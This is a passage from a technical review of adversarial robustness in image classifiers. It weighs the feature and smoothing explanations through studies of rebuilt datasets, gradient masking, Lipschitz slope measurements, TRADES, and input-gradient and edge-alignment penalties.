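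Random changes to an image usually undo a bug but not an ordinary adversarial example. After the random crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label, whereas 85.7% of deliberately constructed bugs went back to the correct one. Plots of the loss around a bug show a narrow, sharp dip.

This suggested a test with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the loss under the worst small change to the network's weights rather than its input. The method raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of adversarial examples scoring below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2%. It had no effect at 8/255, where robust accuracy was below 1% with or without it. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changed the shared features averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) both with and without the method, compared with 0.051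 (about 13/255) for an adversarially trained network.

Here a kind of flattening improved robustness but left the features about as fragile as before, and the improvement disappeared once the attacker could reach those features. This favours the feature view at the budgets people usually test. The evidence is indirect because flatness with respect to the weights differs from a small slope with respect to the input.

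### One pattern, two kinds of feature

Springer and colleagues doubted that robust and non-robust features can be separated, as the rebuilt datasets require. They distinguished a feature, which a network computes, from a pattern, which is present in the image. A non-robust feature might respond to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to what people see. It might also respond to a small part of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, while a robust feature responds to the whole dog.

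They trained networks on relabelled images, where only non-robust features are useful, and tested them on images rewritten to match a robust network, where supposedly only robust features are useful. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, accuracy should be at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, it was between 21% and 24% for the four robust networks they used. With fixed targets, which guard against leakage, it was between 11% and 15%, barely above chance. The result was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the fixed-target network scored between 21% and 25% and chance is 11%.

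The CIFAR-10 margins are small, but the fixed-target network has learned to associate robust features with the wrong classes, so without any overlap its accuracy should have been below chance. The test set is a bigger concern, because the network may be using non-robust patterns that remain in the rewritten images. There is evidence, described below, that some do remain.

If Springer and colleagues are right, the two explanations of robustness are harder to separate. A network that switches from the texture of the dog's nose to the dog's outline has changed its features. But it might instead average the same texture over a larger area. It would then respond less sensitively to the same pattern, which one could fairly call smoothing.

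### Are non-robust features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can be useful for supervised classification while carrying little information about the image. For example, if every training picture of a cat has a small mark stamped on it, the network will learn to treat the mark as evidence of a cat. The researchers propose that a real feature should also help under other ways of learning.

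They tried three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning makes the activations for two altered copies of an image similar, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. They trained each method on the rebuilt images and added a linear classifier on top. They then divided its test accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with original images, and called this ratio relative usefulness. The lowest ratio across the three methods and supervised learning was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set on CIFAR-10, and 0.672 and 0.134 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

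Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

The comparison puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. Each image in the non-robust set shows one thing but is labeled as another, and the pattern that supports the label has a length of at most 0.5. Training without labels doesn't particularly favor keeping such a faint pattern. It favors keeping the visible content, which doesn't help predict the labels in this dataset. This may partly explain the low scores.

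Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the other methods. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.71% under supervised learning, so each way of learning seems to have its own brittle features. Li and colleagues prefer to call these "shortcuts", which may well be a better name. But an ordinary supervised network that relies on such patterns is fragile whether or not they count as real features, so the explanation of its fragility still holds.

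### The robust set under stronger attacks

The robust set faces the more damaging challenge. Ilyas and colleagues published before AutoAttack and measured robustness mainly with PGD. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) rebuilt the set with an ℓ∞ robust network, trained four kinds of convolutional network on it, and attacked them at 8/255. A small three-layer network kept 52.91% accuracy under PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack, where the best of the four kept 0.40%. They also tested the ℓ2 set that Ilyas and colleagues had released. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0.2% to 7% across networks at a budget of about 0.5, and from 7% to 26% at about 0.25.

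The failure was gradient masking. The component of AutoAttack that raises the usual loss did barely better than PGD, leaving the small network with 52.18% accuracy, while the gradient-free Square Attack left it with 0.03%.

Tsilivis and colleagues had already developed their own method for making robust data. They used a formula that approximates a very wide network's predictions directly from its training images to compute how each image affects the error under attack, then adjusted the images to reduce that error. On CIFAR-10, the small network trained on the adjusted images had 67.03% accuracy under PGD, about twice its accuracy with adversarial training, but again 0.00% under AutoAttack.

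Li and colleagues got a better but still weak result with the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues. When the dataset was built from an ℓ2-robust network, ordinary training on it gave 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy under PGD was only slightly higher, at 14.35%, so there was little gradient masking. When the dataset was built from an ℓ∞-robust network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.52% with ordinary training and 0.23% with contrastive learning.

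They attribute the disagreement to data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images, which Tsilivis and colleagues had left out. They tested this by training on the ℓ2 robust set with and without augmentation. Flips and crops raised accuracy under attack from 4.27% to 12.37% at 4/255, and from 8.24% to 19.49% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Random cropping accounted for nearly all of the gain. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose only from 77.82% to 81.79%.

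Augmentation clearly matters, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the networks trained without it still did better than most of those in the earlier study. Tsilivis and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 50 for Li and colleagues. They also chose the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy under PGD, which favours networks that mask their gradients. Ilyas and colleagues had tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second attack whose loss is harder to mask, and neither lowered accuracy by more than 2 points. The collapse to zero seems more likely to come from one training recipe than from the robust set itself.

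Ordinary training on the robust set gives some robustness, but much less than adversarial training. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it keeps about 20% accuracy, compared with none for ordinary training on the original data and about 70% for adversarial training. At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the benefit is close to zero. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 2.0% accuracy at that budget even under PGD, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

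Even the 20% isn't fully robustness from data alone, because an adversarially trained network had to shape the images first. The method of Tsilivis and colleagues, which used no such network, produced only masking.

There are two proposed explanations for the missing robustness. Li and colleagues conclude that the data are not the only source of vulnerability and that training also has to address weaknesses in the model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* disputes this. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful adversarial examples against the new network scored below 0.1, so most of them changed features that other networks trained on the same set also use. If the new network had learned only robust features, the remaining adversarial examples should mostly have been bugs.

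As a further check, the experimenters used the new network to rewrite the images a second time. By eye, they judged that the rewritten images looked like their starting images, as they do when an ordinary network guides the rewriting. This agrees with the scores. The new network had evidently learned non-robust features from a dataset meant to exclude them.

That is more a problem for the method of rebuilding data than for the feature view. Matching a robust network's activations ensures that an image contains the patterns this network responds to, but not that a new network trained on the image will respond to them in the same way. If a robust pattern has small predictive parts, ordinary training can use those parts. The dataset limits which features a network can learn but doesn't determine them, so the early conclusion that vulnerability is mainly a property of the dataset was too strong.

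### How smooth are the networks trained on the robust set?

Nobody seems to have measured this properly. Ilyas and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* report neither Lipschitz constants nor ratios of margin to slope for these networks. Tsilivis and colleagues come closest, having tracked the size of the input gradient of the loss while the small network trained on the robust set. The gradient shrank towards zero on test images that the network classified correctly and grew rapidly on those it got wrong.

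The shrinking gradient does not mean that the network became smooth. With two classes and a gap g between their scores, the usual loss is log(1 + exp(−g)), and its gradient is

−∇g / (1 + exp(g))

At a gap of 20 the denominator is about 485 million, so the gradient of the loss practically disappears however steep g is. This happens when a network is extremely confident, as Tsilivis and colleagues found these networks were on nearly all test images.

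The smoothness guarantee implies that the networks were steep. If AutoAttack succeeds on an image at 8/255, the safe radius m/L can be no larger than 8/255, so L must be at least 255/8, or about 32, times the margin m. For an image with a margin of 20, L must be at least about 640. AutoAttack succeeded on nearly every image, so the bound holds for nearly all of them.

The networks that Li and colleagues trained with augmentation kept some real robustness, and for them the same argument covers only the images that the attack broke, not the more interesting ones that withstood it. A useful experiment would measure the ratio of margin to slope in three networks of the same design: one trained ordinarily on the original images, one trained ordinarily on the robust set, and one trained adversarially. If the ratio were higher for the network trained on the robust set than for the one trained on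 the original images, the change of data would have produced the smoothness, since ordinary training doesn't penalise slope. Training another network on the control set would show whether rewriting the images has that effect by itself.

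## Measured smoothness and robust accuracy across training methods

Yang and colleagues directly measured the smoothness of networks trained on the original images and compared six training methods. If robustness comes from smoothing, smoother networks should be more robust than others with similar margins.

### The measure and the methods

For each test image x, they searched the region within the attacker's budget for the point x′ that maximises

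‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

where f(x) is the list of scores for all the classes. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the scores, and the denominator is the largest change to any colour value. The average of this ratio over the test images, called the slope below, is an empirical version of the local Lipschitz constant. The search works like PGD with ten steps. It can miss the steepest point, so the true slope may be higher.

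Two of the methods add a penalty to ordinary training. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared length of the loss's input gradient. Local linearity regularisation mainly penalises curvature, measured by how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction within the budget. Robust self-training adds the loss on attacked images, multiplied by a weight λ, to the loss on the originals. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises the average of

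Loss(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of Loss(f(x), f(x′))

The second term compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the original, regardless of the true label. It therefore rewards stability directly, and a larger β gives stability more weight. The remaining methods are ordinary training and adversarial training.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage. Attacks use ten steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet. Slopes are not comparable between the two datasets.

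| Training | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, slope | Restricted ImageNet, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 | 7.89 | 32,228.51 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 | 62.14 | 886.75 |
| Local linearity | 91.44 | 22.05 | 94.68 | 52.62 | 4,795.66 |
| Self-training, λ = 0.5 | 85.11 | 39.58 | 20.67 | 79.24 | 451.57 |
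| Self-training, λ = 1 | 84.61 | 40.89 | 23.15 | 79.69 | 355.43 |
| Self-training, λ = 2 | 83.87 | 41.75 | 23.80 | 81.41 | 394.40 |
| Adversarial | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 | 82.25 | 287.97 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.01 | 79.90 | 2,144.66 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 22.42 | 82.28 | 396.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 | 82.13 | 200.90 |

Adversarial training cuts the slope on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 16 and raises robust accuracy from zero to 43.51%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the more robust methods are mostly smoother too. Across all ten CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between smoothness and robust accuracy is about 0.69.

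Most of the correlation between smoothness and robust accuracy comes from the difference between the seven networks trained on attacked images and the three that weren't. Among the seven, the rank correlation is only about 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on Restricted ImageNet. In self-training on CIFAR-10, putting more weight on attacked images made the network more robust but slightly less smooth. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

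A network can also be too smooth. On MNIST, raising β from 3 to 6 in a small network cut the slope from 7.83 to 2.87, but robust accuracy fell from 96.66% to 93.68%, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell too.

### Equal slopes, unequal robustness

Networks trained with gradient regularisation and with TRADES (β = 1) have almost the same slope on CIFAR-10, 28.53 and 28.01, but the TRADES network has twice the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, the TRADES network has more than twice the slope of the gradient-regularised one, yet its robust accuracy is 18 points higher. A low slope by this measure is therefore not enough to explain robustness. We need to consider more mundane explanations before crediting the difference to features.

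The weak attack doesn't explain why TRADES scored higher than gradient regularisation. Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 19.15% for gradient regularisation and 42.22% for TRADES, and on Restricted ImageNet it was 60.61% and 79.46%. This attack also relies on gradients, so some masking could remain, but masking would be more likely to inflate the gradient-regularised network's accuracy. The choice of attack seems to matter modestly for TRADES. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports 56.61% robust accuracy for a published TRADES network under 20 steps of PGD, and Croce and colleagues list the same network at 53.08% under AutoAttack.

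Accuracy on unperturbed images explains only a little of the gap in robust accuracy between TRADES and gradient regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network is four points more accurate on unperturbed images. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the TRADES network still classifies 51% correctly after it, compared with 26% for the network trained with gradient regularisation.

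The gradient-regularised network was not robust even on its training images, where its accuracy under attack was only about 25%, compared with 88% for TRADES. The robust methods did generalise poorly. Adversarial training reached 93% accuracy on attacked training images but lost half of that on the test set. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed these gaps between training and test accuracy. It raised the β = 6 TRADES network's robust accuracy to 52.32% and lowered its slope to 8.13. It made the adversarially trained network steeper, with a slope of 31.59, but hardly changed its robust accuracy.

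Yang and colleagues wrote their own version of local linearity regularisation, which kept 14.58% accuracy under the stronger attack, whereas the inventors' network has 52.84% on RobustBench. Later work also gets much better results from gradient penalties. So the table doesn't show how robust a penalty can make a network, but we can still use it to check whether two particular networks with the same slope are equally robust.

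### The missing margins

The most serious alternative explanation is a difference in margins. At a slope of 28, the scores can change by at most about 0.87 in total within the CIFAR-10 budget, so an image with a margin of 2 would be safe, but one with a margin of 0.5 might not be. If the TRADES network had wider margins, its advantage would be compatible with the smoothing view, which concerns the ratio of margin to slope. Yang and colleagues don't report margins, so nobody can compute this ratio from their table.

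Another problem is that some of the sixteenfold fall in slope is probably just a change in the scale of the scores. Multiplying the ordinary network's slope on Restricted ImageNet by the budget gives a total change of about 161. Probabilities can't change by more than 2 in total, so f almost certainly consists of raw scores, which a network can shrink without changing any prediction. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that adversarial training produces much smaller top scores and smaller gaps between the top two. Croce and colleagues likewise found that most ℓ∞-robust networks are underconfident.

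In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) provide evidence that margins matter. They tested variants of adversarial training that give more weight to images near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of these variants did better than plain adversarial training under PGD but worse under the strongest attack in AutoAttack. Plain adversarial training produced one group of training images with small margins and another with large ones. The variants left most margins near zero because they gave the easy images too little weight. A new loss that widens the small margins improved accuracy under AutoAttack. Kanai and colleagues recognise that wider margins help only if the slope doesn't grow in proportion.

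Margins also help identify the images on which a single network is vulnerable. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found correlations of up to 0.86 between an image's margin and its distance from the decision boundary in adversarially robust networks. Such a strong correlation suggests that the slope varies less from image to image than the margin does.

Averaging could also explain the odd result on Restricted ImageNet. Suppose a network has a slope of 100 at 90% of the images and 20,000 at the rest. Its average slope is 2,090, close to that of the TRADES network, even though most of the images are in flat regions. Measuring the slope at each image would show whether this explanation is right.

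The pairs are therefore evidence against the claim that a lower slope by itself makes a network robust. Robustness could still depend on the ratio of margin to slope. The experiment didn't examine features, so it doesn't show whether the networks used different ones. If a wider margin at the same slope does explain the advantage of TRADES, we would still need to explain the margin. One natural explanation, which is the feature view, is that the network uses patterns that differ more between classes, relative to the attacker's budget.

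### What class separation guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove that their distance-based classifier is both accurate and robust if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. For each class i, it computes

f(x)ᵢ = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r

and predicts the class with the lowest value. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by no more than that, so each value has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At an image of class y, the value for y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A perturbation of length r can raise the first by at most 1 and lower the others by at most 1, so it cannot make another class win. In CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, well above the budget.

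The theorem does not show which features training will find, and nobody could build its classifier, because it needs the distance to every possible image of a class, including those outside the training set. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, tested a substitute that gives each test image the label of the closest training image. With distances in the ℓ∞ norm, it correctly labeled only 18.23% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for random guessing. Even when different classes are well separated, images of the same class can be much further apart than the gap between classes, so a new picture of a horse is often closest to a picture of something else.

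Park and colleagues then applied the same nearest-neighbour rule to the activations in a network's penultimate layer. With an ordinary network's activations, the rule reached 92.65% accuracy on unperturbed images and 0% on attacked ones. With an adversarially trained network's activations, it reached 81.80% and 47.82%, close to that network's own 83.77% and 49.18%. Both tests used the same rule, so the difference in robustness must come from the learned features, although those features may themselves differ in smoothness. The attack targeted the network rather than the nearest-neighbour rule, so 47.82% may overstate the rule's robustness.

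Separation doesn't depend on meaningful labels. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the closest pair of training images with different labels was still 0.125 apart, four times the perturbation budget. The same construction would therefore classify these images perfectly and robustly, although their labels follow no pattern. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the test images, and it reached 99.99% robust accuracy on them. This shows that a standard network can represent a robust solution for those images, but it could do so by memorising them.

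Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, also doubt the premise. They suspect that datasets look separated because they are small, and point out that some real cats look like dogs. They also think gradient descent is unlikely to find the smooth classifier. The random-label result somewhat supports their suspicion about dataset size, since the minimum distance between a limited number of images can be large for reasons unrelated to their classes.

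### Other ways to measure smoothness

Croce and colleagues extended the comparison to many of the networks on RobustBench. They let both points in the ratio move within the budget, instead of fixing one at the test image, and ran the search for 50 steps on 256 images. They again found a clear relationship between lower slope and higher robust accuracy across different architectures.

They also measured the slope up to each layer in networks of one design. The ordinary network was the steepest at every layer. Two of the most robust networks were the smoothest at the output but among the steepest in the middle layers, possibly because they used a different activation function. To remove differences of scale, the researchers divided each list of outputs by its Euclidean length, and the robust networks then had slopes of the same order of magnitude at every layer. The corrected slope still doesn't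 measure the margin, because adding the same large number to all the class scores would make the slope at the output much smaller without changing any prediction.

A global Lipschitz constant, which covers all possible inputs, is harder to interpret. Dohmatob and Bietti note that a small constant guarantees stability, but a large one may reflect a steep region where data rarely fall. They prefer to average over the data, using the root-mean-square length of the gradient. For a quadratic function that varies along only one direction, the Lipschitz constant over a ball of typical radius is larger than this average by a factor equal to the square root of the number of input values, or about 55 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. However, their average describes vulnerability only to very small perturbations and can miss a steep band between the data and the decision boundary.

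Nobody can compute the exact global Lipschitz constant of a large network in practice. *LiST* (2026) describes the usual substitute, an upper bound found by multiplying the layers' constants. This bound can be far too high, because the inputs that one layer amplifies most may not be those that the next layer amplifies most. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple fully connected networks that both have about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but have upper bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the smaller upper bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew. The networks also used different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound.

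Nobody seems to have published margin-to-slope ratios for the networks that now rank highest on RobustBench, and the newer measurements mostly come from small networks. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports local Lipschitz constants for a small convolutional network trained in three ways. Verified accuracy here is the share of images for which a proof rules out every attack within the budget.

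| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Accuracy, unperturbed | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.13% | 36.70% |
| Certified | 20.82 | 61.47% | 49.50% |
| Linearity grafting | 16.63 | 71.09% | 52.00% |

Certified training optimises a provable bound on the loss under attack, while linearity grafting replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions. The smoother networks have higher verified accuracy, but they aren't necessarily harder to attack. Proofs work better on smooth networks, so a steep network may resist attacks even when a proof can't rule them out.

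*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) avoids this difficulty by comparing provable local bounds with the results of attacks. It covers two fully connected MNIST networks, both at least 98% accurate, one of which was trained with a penalty on the derivatives of its outputs. At every radius tested, from 1/256 to 1/2, the penalised network had a lower average bound and attacks on it succeeded less often. Because the penalty acted directly on the slope, this result is better evidence for smoothing than a comparison of finished networks, although the penalty may also have changed the features.

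## Penalising input gradients and aligning them with image edges

An experimenter can learn more by imposing either smoothness or a change in features and checking whether the other follows, because comparing finished networks can't show which came first. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tried this in both directions on ImageNet. They trained one network to have small input gradients and another to have input gradients that follow the edges in the image, regardless of the gradients' size. They didn't use adversarial images to train either network.

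Both are Swin Transformers, which split an image into patches and relate nearby patches to one another. They started from weights produced by standard training, as did the adversarially trained network used for comparison.

### From an attack to a penalty

The penalty comes from replacing the inner maximum of adversarial training with an estimate. For a small perturbation δ,

Loss(x + δ) ≈ Loss(x) + ∇Loss(x)·δ

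As with a linear classifier, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation then costs ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so the loss under attack is roughly Loss(x) + ε‖∇Loss(x)‖₁. Training can minimise this without running an attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the objective

0.8·Loss(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇Loss(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 is there because the network receives colour values already divided by it. The penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the loss, so the objective is really a first-order estimate of adversarial training at 6/255.

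The gradient of the loss shrinks on images that the network classifies confidently, so a network could lower this penalty by becoming more confident rather than less sensitive to changes in the input. Something similar happens in a published, ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Ten steps of PGD failed on 0.25% of its images, where the gradient norm averaged 0.030, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack succeeded on all the images where PGD had failed.

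### Nearly as robust as adversarial training

The gradient-penalised network passes that test. The table gives percentage accuracy on unperturbed images and under AutoAttack at three budgets.

| Training | Unperturbed | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.16 |

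At the standard perturbation budget, the penalty recovers 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63% of the computing time. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the result. Accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 54%, only slightly higher than under AutoAttack, and fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. Perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network did less damage than PGD did, leaving 63.59% accuracy.

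The method also worked on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the penalty gave 39.60% accuracy, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. On unperturbed images, the penalty gave higher accuracy, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. Its robust accuracy was about twice what Yang and colleagues got from their gradient penalty.

The two robust Swin networks also have equally steep losses at the test images, with a loss gradient whose Euclidean length averages 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Their robustness is similar too, unlike that of the pairs of networks Yang and colleagues found, which had equal slopes but very unequal robustness.

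So a network doesn't need to train on adversarial examples to become robust, and penalising the slope directly provides most of the robustness. The smoothing view predicted this. The result is also consistent with the feature view, since the easiest way to lower the penalty may be to stop using steep features, as it was in the linear model. The experiment does show that the training method doesn't need to specify which features those are.

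### Why earlier penalties did worse

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun penalised input gradients as early as 1991, to make networks more accurate on new data. By 2019 several groups had tried the idea against adversarial examples, with mixed results. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what such a penalty can be expected to do. Let m be the margin, ∇g the gradient of the gap between the two leading scores, and ω(ε) the largest error that a straight-line estimate of the gap can make within the budget. No perturbation within the budget changes the label if

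m − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖∇g(x)‖\*

A gradient penalty acts on only one of these three quantities. If the margin shrinks along with the gradient, the network becomes no more robust. In a ReLU network, ω(ε) can also be large, because the gradient may jump at a kink very near the training image where it was measured.

Their own networks still used ReLUs. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, under the best of four attacks, a network trained with a strong penalty had 81.5% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 41.3% at 8/255, compared with 77.1% and 54.0% for a network adversarially trained at 8/255. On ImageNet, their most strongly penalised network had 47.2% top-five accuracy at 2/255 but only 4.1% at 8/255. They had trained that network with a penalty on the gradient's Euclidean norm, which is the wrong norm for an ℓ∞ attack.

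Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the activation function separately. They replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, similar functions that are smooth. The swap destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it briefly and did the same for the original ReLU version. They then trained every version with each method.

| Training | Activation | Unperturbed | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
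|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with the smooth GeLU raises accuracy under attack by 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by only one with adversarial training. The ReLU network's 6.82% mainly reflects a failure to learn, rather than fragility in a smooth network. Its accuracy on unperturbed images had also collapsed, and of the images it did classify correctly, it still classified 40% correctly under attack, not far below the 50% for GeLU.

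The reason is that training lowers the penalty using derivatives that describe how the input gradient changes with the weights, and with ReLU these derivatives are incomplete. The input gradient of a ReLU network depends on which units are switched on, and a tiny change in the weights can switch a unit on or off and make the gradient jump. The derivatives treat the pattern of active units as fixed, so they leave out these jumps. With GeLU, units switch gradually, and the derivatives include the effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that, even with smooth activations, performance crashed if the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes or if the learning rate was too high at the start.

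Smooth activations therefore help by letting training find a flat function, not by making the network robust themselves. Finlay and Oberman's results suggest that training can still work on smaller problems when the activation has a kink. They estimated the size of the gradient from the loss at two nearby points instead of differentiating it exactly. They say this also discourages errors in the straight-line approximation of the loss, which may have helped.

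### The remaining gap

Adversarial training is still ahead by 4.6 points at 4/255. The gap is 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 at 1/255, which is the pattern one would expect if the penalty fails where the straight-line estimate does. (The comparison at small budgets slightly flatters the penalty, because an adversarially trained network might do better there if its training had used a smaller budget.)

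Further measurements support this explanation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved in steps from 1,000 test images towards adversarial examples and recorded the slope and curvature at each step. The two robust networks were nearly alike at the original images. A short distance away, the gradient-penalised network had become noticeably more curved, and its slope and loss then rose faster. The penalty had flattened the function at the images, while adversarial training had flattened more of the region the attacker can reach.

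One test is to apply the penalty at perturbed images instead. With random noise added to the images, ten further passes through the data raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. With adversarial perturbations, robust accuracy reached 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training, but that run started from the adversarially trained network and lasted a single pass, so it provides little evidence about what the penalty contributed. A heavier penalty on unperturbed images gave 52.48% robust accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points.

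*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) runs into the same limit on handwritten digits. It replaces the attack with a penalty on the network's sensitivity along a few directions, recomputed at every step. Removing the part of the perturbations that lies along seven of the 784 directions eliminates about two thirds of their effect, while removing seven random directions does almost nothing. The method needs far less computation than adversarial training with 40 attack steps, but is substantially less robust at large perturbation budgets.

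The two robust Swin networks may have different features, but none of this requires it. They are indistinguishable on the experiment's only measure of features.

### Gradients that follow edges

That measure shows where in the picture the network is sensitive. A class gradient is the derivative of one class's score with respect to every colour value. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took its largest absolute value at each pixel and compared it with an edge map, which records how abruptly the picture changes at that pixel. They made the map by filtering the picture for horizontal and vertical changes, squaring the results and adding them. After ordinary training, the correlation between the logarithms of the two was about −0.45, so the network tended to be more sensitive in flat areas such as sky. After adversarial training, the correlation was +0.56.

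It was also +0.56 after training with the gradient penalty, although that objective has no term for edges. As in the linear model, a penalty applied equally to every input value can still have selective effects. Here, the shift towards edges followed the smoothing.

For the reverse intervention, the researchers dropped the penalty on gradient size and added a loss equal to one minus the cosine of the angle between a class gradient and the edge map. The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so the loss does not directly penalise steepness. At each step they picked the class at random, favouring classes with a high predicted probability.

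| Training | Unperturbed | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Edge correlation, class gradient | Edge correlation, loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 | +0.39 |

Edge alignment raised robust accuracy from zero to 35.02%, more than 60% of what adversarial training achieves. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

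The paper reports gradient norms for the ordinary, gradient-penalised and adversarially trained networks, but not for the edge-aligned one. If that network's gradient norm fell, edge alignment may have made it robust indirectly, by making it smooth.

The edge-aligned network's gradient norm very probably fell. In a published, ordinarily trained Swin Transformer of the same size, the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the input sum to 3,892 on average. To first order, an attack at 4/255 would raise that network's loss by at least 61, while guessing at random among a thousand classes gives a loss of 6.9. A network that steep could hardly keep a third of its predictions under attack. The experiment therefore fits the possibility that a change in what the network responds to makes it both smoother and more robust. It can't show that the gradient's direction matters when its size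 stays the same. To settle this, one could measure the edge-aligned network's gradient norm and margins, then compare the network with a gradient-penalised one that has the same ratio of margin to slope.

Of the three networks, the edge-aligned one has the highest correlation for its class gradients but the lowest robust accuracy, so edge alignment evidently does not determine how robust a network is either.

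In an unsuccessful version of the experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 with GeLU to align the absolute value of its class gradient with the edge map. The alignment reached a cosine of 0.96, but accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 2.80%. The version that kept the gradient's sign reached a cosine of only 0.742 but had 25.46% accuracy under the same attack. In the failed network, the gradient lay on the edges, but its sign flipped between neighbouring pixels. The edge map is never negative, so aligning the signed gradient with it discourages such flipping. For the network to be robust, the gradient had to vary smoothly across the image as well as lie on the edges.

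Adding the same function h(x) to every class score changes every class gradient by ∇h but leaves every prediction and probability unchanged. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The edge loss uses the same target for every class, so a network could satisfy part of it through a shared function that plays no role in classification.

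The last column of the table suggests that this happened to some extent. A shared function cancels out of the loss gradient, and the loss gradient's edge correlation is only +0.39. In the other two robust networks, the two correlations are almost equal. But +0.39 is still far above the ordinary network's −0.44, which means much of the change was real.

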